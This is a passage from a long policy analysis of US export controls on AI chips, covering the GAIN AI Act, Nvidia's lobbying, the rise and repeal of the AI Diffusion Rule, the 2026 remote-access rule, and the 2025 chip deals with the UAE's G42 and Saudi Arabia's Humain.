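Without that certification, BIS would have to deny the license.

The backlog test was the strictest part of the bill. It applied to comparable chips that used similar production lines or supplies, so an overdue American order for Blackwell chips might have blocked a shipment of H20s. The bill also covered data-center chips with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. This would have included the H20, which has about 4,000, and written into law the kind of memory limit that BIS left out in 2023.

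The September version, in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), was broader in some ways. It required licenses for exports to every country outside certain favored groups, and it included a nonbinding statement that the Commerce Department should deny licenses for all chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. The November version dropped both provisions and added an exemption for American companies that BIS designated as "trusted".

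### Was there a shortage?

Nvidia called the bill unnecessary because it saw no shortage to fix. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) that "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply" were trying to overturn Trump's AI plan. The company also said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, according to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*

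A week after the amendment appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, responded in a joint letter to senators with the conservative think tank American Compass. The groups quoted Huang telling investors in August that "Everything's sold out." They added that Blackwell chips had been booked about 12 months ahead in late 2024, and that chips for China used the same scarce memory and packaging lines. Their best argument was that if Nvidia really had plenty of chips, it could serve every American customer, sign the certification and go on selling to China.

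The GAIN AI Act would have had costs even without a chip shortage. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that foreign buyers would offer less if they knew an American buyer could take the deal at the last minute. It also objected that a "backlog" depended on what counted as a standard delivery time, which regulators could dispute after the fact. Huang's remark is partly defensible for the same reason, since a factory can be sold out for a year and still deliver every order on the agreed date. Still, Nvidia told investors that demand exceeded supply and told Congress that supply was no problem, and it had a commercial reason for each statement.

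### Why Microsoft and Amazon backed it

Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the bill, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Meta and Google did not comment. Priority access to chips was the obvious attraction for a cloud company, though Amazon and Microsoft did not seem to need it. In late October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power", though chips might become the problem later. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that the company had been short of space or electricity for the past few years, but not really of chips. Brookings, which receives donations from both companies, cited these remarks in arguing against the bill.

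The exemption for trusted companies probably mattered more to them. Under the 2023 rules, American cloud providers needed a license even for their own data centers in the Gulf. Although the bill would have tightened controls on Nvidia, it would have let these Nvidia customers skip that license if they qualified as trusted companies and owned and controlled the chips there. To qualify, a company would have had to meet security standards, keep most of its computing power in the United States and limit ownership by investors from countries such as China. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025) reported that the bill's corporate backers favored this clause because it would make their global operations easier.

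Amazon and Microsoft had other reasons to welcome limits on Nvidia's sales. Chinese cloud providers compete with them abroad and would be weaker with worse chips. Lower Chinese demand would also reduce Nvidia's power to raise prices. And both companies design their own AI chips as alternatives to Nvidia's.

Anthropic's support for the bill is harder to interpret because it fits either a safety motive or a commercial one. The company has a safety rationale for keeping advanced chips out of China, but it also competes with Chinese AI developers and needs a great deal of computing power.

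The bill's design is odd for a security measure, because it would have let BIS license a chip sale once American customers had all they wanted, even if the chip would still help China's military. CSIS's commentary called this protectionism. The bill's supporters were fairly open about the economic aim. *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* described small businesses and startups waiting in line behind Chinese technology giants. Brad Carson, who signed the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Gizmodo that the act would be a win for "economic competitiveness and national security".

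There is still a reasonable security argument for the bill. While chips are scarce, each one an American company buys is one China doesn't get, and a lead in computing power has military value. Fedasiuk (2025), in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*, thought the bill fit the administration's own objectives and was baffled that the administration opposed it. But this argument depends on a shortage. A senator worried only about China's military would more likely have proposed a ban, which is close to what the nonbinding part of the September version asked for.

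### The White House campaign and December 3

In September, Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the act. The administration worried that the act would undermine the plan to flood world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. The Senate passed it anyway on October 9 as part of its version of the defense bill. The House version had no comparable provision, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it.

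*White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported on November 20 that White House officials were lobbying members of Congress against the bill. On December 3, Huang came to Washington and met Trump to discuss export controls. He also went to House Speaker Mike Johnson's office and spoke privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which was responsible for the bill. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota called it "a very healthy discussion". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee, stayed away and told reporters, "I don't consider him to be an objective, credible source" (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). Democrats were not invited. Warren demanded that Huang testify in public, and he did so before the same committee exactly a year later.

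The act was already out of the defense bill by then. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported the decision shortly before 1 p.m. in Washington on the day of Huang's meetings. Negotiators do not usually settle a disputed clause in a single morning, so the meetings probably did not cause the act's removal. The White House's opposition since September is a better explanation, and the act was easier to drop because the House had never adopted it. The longer version of the story, Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, called the outcome a loss for Microsoft and Amazon.

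Nvidia may still deserve much of the credit if Huang persuaded the White House. But the president's advisers had their own reasons to oppose the act. It would have limited their freedom to bargain with China over chips, and Sacks already wanted to sell more of them.

### Nvidia's account of its aims

Nvidia states openly in *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) that it takes part in policymaking "to advance the long-term interests of the company and its shareholders." Huang says these interests coincide with the country's. He told reporters on December 3 that he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", which is roughly what the GAIN AI Act was meant to ensure. He also said that restrictions had not slowed China, and he has long argued that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

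That day Huang also said that Nvidia could no longer sell weakened chips to China because "They won't accept that." Nvidia had designed the A800, the H800 and the H20 on the assumption that China would accept them. Huang's claim may well have been true by then, since Chinese alternatives had improved. It also helped Nvidia's case for selling the much stronger H200, which the company was waiting for permission to do.

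In his 2026 testimony, Huang described his talks with Trump as a way to give the president useful insight, and called helping Trump succeed "a great honor". Huang may believe all of this. A chief executive who thinks exports make the country safer would lobby in much the same way as one who only wants the revenue.

### Wins and losses

The table lists the main decisions on Nvidia's chips from 2022 to 2025.

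| Date | Decision | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License requirement for the A100 and H100 in China | Lost |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | No control on the A800 and H800 | Won |
| October 2023 | License requirement for the A800 and H800 | Lost |
| November 2023 to January 2025 | No control on the H20 | Won |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Lost |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Lost, after a brief reprieve |
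| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule | Won |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales to China reopened | Won, for 15% of sales |
| Late 2025 | No approval of a weakened Blackwell chip for China | Lost |
| December 2025 | GAIN AI Act left out of the defense bill | Won |
| December 2025 | H200 approved for China | Won, for 25% of sales |

Nvidia lost four of the first six and won four of the last five. Its results improved as Huang got close to Trump, which is what one would expect if access worked. But at about the same time, a new administration took office that disliked its predecessor's rules and had an adviser who judged controls by market share. Later in the year, it also wanted a trade truce with China. Access can also result from agreement, because officials who already favor exports have good reason to invite the largest exporter.

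Nvidia's lobbying budget explains little of its success in shaping export policy. The company had few or no lobbyists when it won its two early victories by designing the A800 and the H20 to fit the rules. In 2025, it spent the least on lobbying in the second quarter, $620,000, when the administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. AMD got the same relief as Nvidia in August, although its chief executive was not known for visiting the president. AMD might not have won it alone, since a decision that Nvidia's Jensen Huang obtained for the H20 would naturally cover AMD's equivalent chip.

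Access to Trump did not always get Nvidia what it wanted. Huang attended a $1 million dinner, and within weeks Nvidia lost its H20 sales to China. In the autumn, Trump seemed open to allowing a weakened Blackwell chip for China, but important cabinet members opposed it and Nvidia did not get approval. Access seems to have helped most when the president's advisers were already sympathetic.

The few days around the Mar-a-Lago dinner come closest to a clean test of Nvidia's influence. Officials had a finished plan, Huang attended the dinner, and the White House put the plan on hold. No one has reported any new information about the H20's military value in that time. This is better evidence than the yearly pattern because fewer other things could have changed in a few days. But the account rests on anonymous sources, and BIS's staff shortage or the trade war with China, which was escalating that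 same week, could also explain the pause.

Even if Huang influenced a decision, the motive for it may not have been commercial. If he convinced Trump that selling chips would weaken Huawei and so protect American security, Trump acted for a security reason, even though the argument came from someone selling chips. The motive was commercial if Trump agreed because Nvidia had promised to build data centers. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that national security officials were frustrated by Huang's efforts to persuade Trump on the H200. Their frustration suggests that Huang's arguments influenced Trump, but it doesn't show which argument persuaded him.

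## The AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule was Nvidia's first win of 2025. BIS had issued the rule on January 13, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. Earlier chip controls applied to China and to countries from which chips might reach China. This rule required a license to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favored buyers, and controlled AI models for the first time. The Trump administration announced two days before the deadline that it would rescind the rule, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months.

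### Three groups of countries

The rule grouped countries by how freely buyers there could get chips. The top group was the United States and 18 allies. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text, lists the allies as Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company with its headquarters and data center in this group needed no license. It only had to promise not to pass the chips to outsiders or let outsiders rent them to train the most advanced models.

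The bottom group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS would review applications from their companies under a presumption of denial, even if the chips were going somewhere else.

Every other country was in the middle group. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) puts their number at more than 120. They included India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states, along with NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. The rule put ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top group and the other 17 in the middle. For each middle-group country, BIS would presume approval of license applications until the licensed chips reached a combined TPP of 790 million for 2025 to 2027. After that it would deny applications.

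### The cap in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 49,899 chips

BIS probably based the cap on 50,000 H100s, since several other limits in the rule also equal almost exactly round numbers of H100s. The cap was a total for all three years, and chips shipped before 2025 didn't count toward it. Because BIS set the cap in TPP, it allowed fewer chips of each new generation. Nvidia's B200, an early Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cap would have allowed only about 22,000 of them.

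A government could get its cap raised by up to 100%, to about 99,800 H100s, by giving the United States assurances. The rule did not specify what these assurances had to contain, which gave American officials leverage in negotiations.

Small orders did not count toward the cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips and a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. All subsidiaries of a parent company shared this allowance, so a large buyer could not get more by ordering through many small firms.

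Bigger buyers could apply for "validated end user" status, under which BIS approved the company in advance instead of reviewing each shipment. A national authorization covered one company's data centers in one country. It allowed about 40,000 H100s at first, 100,000 by the last quarter of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027, none of which counted toward the country's cap. One approved company could therefore have ended up with more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary license holders in its country combined.

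The cap was therefore much looser than it appears from the headline number. But a company could far exceed it only by accepting American terms, and a national authorization generally also depended on an arrangement between its government and the United States.

### What approved data centers had to do

An approved company had to meet the security standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The core server areas could not have windows. The company also needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes.

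Approved companies also had to report their chips to BIS twice a year. Applicants for national status had to explain how they would prove the chips were still in the right country, for instance by timing signals to secure servers nearby. They had to screen staff for links to the Chinese government and have no ties to military end users. They had to show they no longer depended on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies.

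Most of these conditions reduce a risk that officials cited. Counting and locating chips makes diversion harder, and guards and network security make theft harder. The condition on Chinese equipment is more ambiguous because it protects a data center against sabotage and against pressure from a Chinese supplier, but it also meant that Nvidia's approved customers could not turn to Huawei.

### Limits on American cloud companies

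Companies from the top group of countries could apply for a universal authorization, which let them build data centers in most of the world without separate approval for each country. In return, they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

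Under the rule, an American cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia. That limit was still higher than Malaysia's entire cap for ordinary licenses. A Malaysian competitor would have had to share the national cap or obtain its own authorization. The rule therefore restricted American cloud companies abroad but gave the largest of them an advantage over local rivals.

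The limits of 25% and 7% have a plausible security purpose, because they would have kept any one foreign government from gaining much power over American computing. The requirement to keep half in the United States is harder to explain on security grounds, since a well-guarded chip in Norway is not much easier for China to reach than one in Texas. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, gives a more likely reason: it was essential "that we do not offshore this critical technology". That is partly industrial policy, although a government can also protect data centers more easily on its own soil.

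### The control on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies them has the model. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send certain weights to any country, with an exception for well-secured facilities belonging to companies from the top group of countries. BIS would presume denial of license applications for recipients headquartered outside that group.

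The control covered closed models, whose weights are unpublished, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. A closed model was exempt if its training had taken less computation than a developer would need to match the best published model, so the threshold would have risen as developers published stronger models. The rule did not control published weights.

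BIS applied the same extraterritorial approach to model weights as to chips, so weights that a foreign company produced on controlled chips were also subject to US jurisdiction, wherever the training took place. Foreigners could still use an American model over the internet, since the rule did not restrict access through a developer's own servers.

The country cap alone would not have prevented anyone from training a model of this size. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 50,000 of them ran together at 40% of that speed, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days:

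10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 5.05 million seconds

The other provisions gave stronger protection. Approved companies needed BIS permission to train such a model outside the top group, or for a customer from outside it.

### Safety and rivalry in the same rule

In 2022, BIS justified its controls by what China might do with American chips. The preamble to the 2025 rule, in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), adds a danger that doesn't depend on China. It cites an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and a Homeland Security finding that governments and non-state groups could benefit. BIS argued that a model trained on chemical or biological data might give people instructions and help them fix their mistakes. The preamble also mentions cyberattacks and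 mass surveillance.

The weight control and the cybersecurity conditions rested mostly on this safety rationale. Approved companies had to store controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection. If someone could extract a model through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface. These precautions make sense against criminal groups as well as Chinese spies. The presumption of denial for weights also applied to companies from India and Brazil, which suggests that China's use of the models was not the only concern.

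Rivalry with China explains the bottom group, the checks on owners and staff, and the condition on Chinese equipment. The country cap served two purposes. It limited how many chips smugglers or Chinese cloud customers could reach through third countries, and it helped concentrate advanced training in what Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* describes as "only a handful of countries".

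The rule also had an economic aim, which the Biden White House stated openly when it said that the world's AI should run "on American rails". David Sacks later had a similar aim, but he wanted to sell more chips by removing obstacles to sales. The Biden administration hoped to achieve it by making access conditional on security.

### The objections and the replies

According to the risk-research firm Kharon, Nvidia was the rule's best-known critic. Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle complained that the administration had drafted the rule in secret and that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. Oracle's Ken Glueck warned that it would give Chinese suppliers much of the world market. Microsoft president Brad Smith objected to the limits on quantity and argued that countries unsure of getting American chips would turn to China.

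All three companies had money at stake, but in different ways. Nvidia would have lost money from almost any limit on the number of chips. Microsoft was well placed to get a universal authorization, which might have given it an advantage over smaller cloud companies, but it would still have had to keep its foreign data centers within the rule's percentage limits. Its opposition suggests that it valued growth abroad more than protection from rivals.

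Governments objected to their status under the rule as well as to its limits on chips. The European Commission responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. That response is hard to dismiss as a sales argument, because the rule put Poland, a NATO ally, in the same group as countries with no US alliance. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* criticized the rule for giving every middle-group country the same cap, regardless of size. The uniform cap also weakens the security case, because the risk of diversion differs between Switzerland and Malaysia, and a control designed around that risk would probably have given them different limits.

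The Biden administration had answers to some of these objections. The White House argued that the rule would simplify licensing for large and small orders, and the exemption for 1,700 H100s a year would have spared most universities and ordinary businesses from needing a license. In its January announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the rule as creating paths for "trusted partners" to get the technology. BIS also noted in the preamble that companies had 120 days to study the rule and comment before they had to comply.

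Those answers address the paperwork better than the diplomacy. Giving allies a way to obtain more chips did little to satisfy those that objected to needing one. The timing also worked against the rule, because the officials who wrote it would not be in office to negotiate the exceptions it depended on. The Washington Times (2025) described the rule as an attempt to make the next administration work from Biden's blueprint.

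The prediction that buyers would turn to China was harder to test because it depended on whether Chinese companies could make enough good chips to export. It was never tested, because BIS never enforced the rule.

### The May 2025 announcement

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" by burdening companies with new requirements and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kharon observed that these reasons matched the industry's criticisms.

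BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising to replace it with "a much simpler rule" that would ensure American dominance in AI. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that BIS gave no timeline for the replacement and did not describe its contents.

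BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, which Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists:

- A policy statement on chips used to train AI models warned that helping certain foreign parties, such as Chinese companies, could require a license if the seller or cloud provider knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.
- Advice to industry described warning signs of diversion and the checks that companies should make on their customers.
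- Guidance on China's own advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend, warned that using them could violate US export rules.

All three interpreted existing rules. They kept pressure on China but did not replace the Diffusion Rule's chip caps, data center standards or control on model weights.

The reasons BIS gave are believable, but they don't explain why it rescinded the whole rule. BIS could have dropped the caps and the country groups, which caused most of the diplomatic trouble, and kept the security standards for very large data centers. Discarding those standards as well suggests that the administration either did not share its predecessor's worry about stolen models or did not think it justified the burden on companies. The administration announced large chip agreements with Gulf states the same week, and the caps would have been an obstacle to them.

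### A rule that stayed on the books

The rescission had not yet taken legal effect. One version of the May press release said that the Commerce Department had "announced" the rescission, and another said that it had "initiated" it. The department later told GAO that "initiated" was correct and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS finished repealing it.

In May 2026, GAO concluded that the Commerce Department's refusal to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) rejects the argument that officials were only describing how they would use their discretion, because they had suspended obligations for everyone. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress would have had 60 days to disapprove the change through special procedures.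 The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

By using a press release to stop enforcement, the administration arguably delayed by 18 months the explanation it owed two congressional committees before amending the regulations. Congress probably would not have saved the rule anyway, so the delay matters more for the gap it left in the record.

The shortcut also created confusion about Chinese companies outside China. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers needed a license to supply advanced chips to any subsidiary of a Chinese company, wherever it was located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might already have bought Blackwell chips abroad without licenses, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

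The text of the 2025 rule suggests how a gap could have opened in the controls on Chinese-owned companies outside China. The 2023 rule had specifically covered these companies. In 2025, BIS narrowed that provision to weaker chips and certain memory, because the new worldwide license requirement already covered the strongest chips. When officials stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, the older wording was no longer there to cover those chips. If chips did get through this way, it was probably by accident, since an administration trying to help Chinese buyers would hardly have issued warnings about them on the same day.

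### The draft that asked for investment

The promised replacement was delayed. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's published agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and create a more streamlined framework.

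The draft would have required foreign companies to invest in the United States in connection with chip purchases, according to 3DTested's *US Govt Revokes Controversial AI Hardware Export Rule*, which relays a Reuters report. An official told Reuters that the proposal had never gotten past an early stage.

The draft's investment requirement is hard to defend on security grounds. If a company in Riyadh pays for a factory in Ohio, its data center in Riyadh is no safer from theft and its chips are no easier to track. The Biden administration had also used access to chips as leverage, but mostly to get security commitments. The draft is good evidence that some officials wanted to use general licensing rules for commercial gain. It is much weaker evidence about the Trump administration as a whole, which dropped the draft.

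### The November 2026 rule

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, when it published its rule on remote access to chips. Months earlier, the Tom's Hardware article *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had called the planned measure a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". This description is fair for the chip controls, but the new rule has no equivalent of the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

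The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own regulations, so the wording suggests that the push to tighten controls came from outside the Commerce Department, and perhaps that Commerce wanted people to know it.

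The new rule restored the license requirements for the countries that had needed licenses before 2025 and extended them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS kept the old rule's exception for companies that make chips and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad. The table shows what happened to the main safeguards.

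| Safeguard in the 2025 rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement for the strongest chips | Replaced by requirements for China, other listed countries and Chinese-owned companies anywhere |
| Caps for middle-group countries | Gone |
| Security standards for approved data centers | Gone, along with the approval program |
| Limits on where cloud companies put their computing power | Gone |
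| License requirement for closed model weights | Gone |
| Limits on training advanced models for outside customers | Narrowed to customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries, but extended to other uses |

The last of these controls is stricter than its predecessor in some ways. It applies once a data center provides such customers with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). It also covers running models, whereas the 2025 limits on cloud services covered only training the most advanced ones. But BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

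American companies keep their advantage, because they can send chips to their own data centers in the five newly listed countries without a license if the exporter reports the shipments. In 2025, an American company that wanted comparable freedom had to meet detailed standards for guards, staff and network security. Now the main qualification is a US headquarters. That requirement makes sense if the worry is diversion, since a large American company has a lot to lose from smuggling chips to China, but it does little to stop someone from breaking into a poorly protected data center and copying a model.

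The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never really answered the safety rationale for the 2025 rule. It could have argued that developers already protect their weights well enough, or that good open models make a control on closed ones pointless, but its May 2025 announcement dealt with innovation and diplomacy instead. The summary and background of its November 2026 rule again mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but as things that companies from rival countries might support with American computing power. That explanation does not include the non-expert with a stolen model, who was central to the 2025 rule.

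In June 2026, the Commerce Department was still declining to enforce the general rule on weights, but it briefly used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. Under the 2025 rule, every developer would have known in advance which models needed a license and how officials would judge the application.

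## The Gulf chip deals

President Trump was touring the Gulf the week his administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. During the trip, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed on a plan for chip sales far above the rule's country cap, and Saudi Arabia set out similar ambitions. The chips took much longer to arrive because the license requirement the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had imposed on the Gulf in October 2023 still applied.

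### G42 and China

BIS based the 2023 requirement largely on country lists it already had. The UAE was on the missile technology list, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). But American officials' main worry about AI chips in the UAE was one company, G42.

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, the chairman of its sovereign wealth fund and a brother of its president, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). G42 built some of its infrastructure with Huawei. US intelligence reportedly learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that China used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, including software to optimize their flight. Middle East Eye took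 this account from the Financial Times, which relied on unnamed sources. If the account is right, G42 had already made the kind of transfer that export controls are meant to prevent, though with software rather than chips.

G42 later promised to give up its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under a binding security framework that both governments helped develop, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, The Jerusalem Post reported. Skeptics thought the break with China was partly cosmetic, because another Abu Dhabi firm took over G42's China fund. Still, the license requirement gave Washington leverage, because G42 wanted American chips and had to distance itself from China to have a chance of getting them.

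### The May 2025 agreements

The largest project was a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. A preliminary agreement would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year. G42 would have received one-fifth of them, and most of the rest would have gone to American companies operating there. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that each gigawatt takes about 500,000 chips. The full campus would therefore hold about 2.5 million, or five years of imports under the agreement.

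Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain announced plans for 600,000 chips over three years.

Both countries also pledged investment. The UAE had announced earlier in 2025 that it would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Tahnoon told Trump about the pledge at the White House. It exceeded all existing Emirati direct investment in the country, which BIS later valued at just over $1 trillion. The UAE also agreed to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion during Trump's visit.

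Officials described the chip deals in terms of both security and market share. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised "strong security guarantees" against diversion, and White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan said the partnerships would "help lock in the American tech stack", according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025).

### Six months of waiting

In the months after the trip, US officials delayed the Emirati sales because they feared China could gain access to the chips. They were also debating whether to sell directly to a company Tahnoon controlled, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Middle East Eye.

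The Commerce Department also reportedly held off authorizing sales until it had pressed the UAE to make good on its investment pledges, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). This is better evidence of a commercial motive than the pledges themselves, because governments often announce investments and arms or technology deals together, and the overlap may mean little. But if a department holds back a license until the buyer invests in the United States, it is using export controls to obtain the investment.

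The first licenses, in the fall of 2025, went to American operators. Microsoft announced in November that it had received permission in September to ship enough GB300s, a recent Blackwell chip, to match the computing power of 60,400 A100s. That is probably between 5,000 and 7,500 GB300s, depending on how Microsoft converted between the two chips. Starting with American companies made sense for security, since they had more to lose from breaking US law and would control the chips themselves. It also gave them a head start over G42 in its own market.

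On November 19, the day after Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300s, or the equivalent in other chips, to each of G42 and Humain. G42's limit was about a third of the 100,000 chips it had hoped to receive each year. Officials who wanted only the money would have had little reason to set the limit so low, which suggests that the security objections had some effect.

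### One approval compared with the old cap

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the UAE's three-year cap for ordinary licenses would have been a TPP of 790 million. To compare G42's approval with that limit, one needs the TPP of a GB300. Nvidia advertises about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for each processor, without the sparsity shortcut:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion

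2.1 billion ÷ 790 million ≈ 2.7

G42's single approval was therefore equivalent to about 133,000 H100s, or about 2.7 times the country's cap for 2025 to 2027. The table applies the same calculation to the larger plans, assuming that every chip is a GB300.

| Sale or plan | Chips | TPP | Multiple of one country's three-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's approval, November 2025 | 35,000 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 |
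| G42's share of the May 2025 plan, per year | 100,000 | 6 billion | 7.6 |
| The whole May 2025 plan, per year | 500,000 | 30 billion | 38 |
| Humain's plan, over three years | 600,000 | 36 billion | 46 |

The result depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two of these processors, and counting each module as one chip would double the approval to 5.3 times the cap. But the Middle East Institute's estimate implies two kilowatts per chip, which fits a single processor better. Even if a GB300 had only the 36,000 TPP of the older B200, the approval would be 1.6 times the cap.

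Under the Biden administration's rule, G42 could also have obtained chips outside the cap by applying for a national authorization, which would have allowed it up to 320,000 H100s by 2027. Given how quickly its chips actually arrived, that limit probably wouldn't have constrained it. Meeting the rule's published security standards and its condition on Chinese equipment would have been harder, given G42's history with Huawei. The amount approved in November was large but conceivable under that rule, and the approval differed mainly in its conditions.

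### What is public about the conditions

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. It wrote that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that some details were still undecided when it announced the approvals. BIS would monitor compliance, and the statement mentions no outside assessor.

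The licenses limited Chinese customers' remote access to the data centers, according to Just Security. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities on diversion. Nobody has published how often BIS counts the chips, who may rent them, what protects the models that run on them, or what happens if G42 breaks the terms.

Some secrecy is normal, since the law shields individual licenses from disclosure and publishing a detailed security plan would help a thief. But that doesn't explain the lack of a general standard, which the Diffusion Rule showed was possible. The Middle East Institute strongly supported the deals but also asked the Commerce Department to publish the requirements, arguing that companies needed to know the rules before investing. In August 2026, House Democrats wrote to Lutnick, still asking for the text of any agreements with the UAE on diversion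 (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

G42 has begun to propose standards of its own. In February 2026, it announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" as part of Pax Silica, a State Department effort to secure the AI supply chain. G42 knows how its data centers work, but it is an odd choice to help define safe handling of American chips, because officials once considered adding it to the Entity List.

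Without the text of the deals, outsiders cannot tell whether the conditions reduced the risk that officials cited. The limit on Chinese access, if BIS enforced it, is fairly good evidence of a security motive. The investment pledges are the only other major condition reported in any detail, and they are unrelated to diversion.

### The strategic case for the deals

Supporters of the deals believe the United States needs more computing power than it can easily build at home. The Middle East Institute describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon" that the side with the most capacity wins. The Gulf states have cheap energy and a lot of capital, and they can build quickly. Before the war with Iran, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, compared with two years in the United States.

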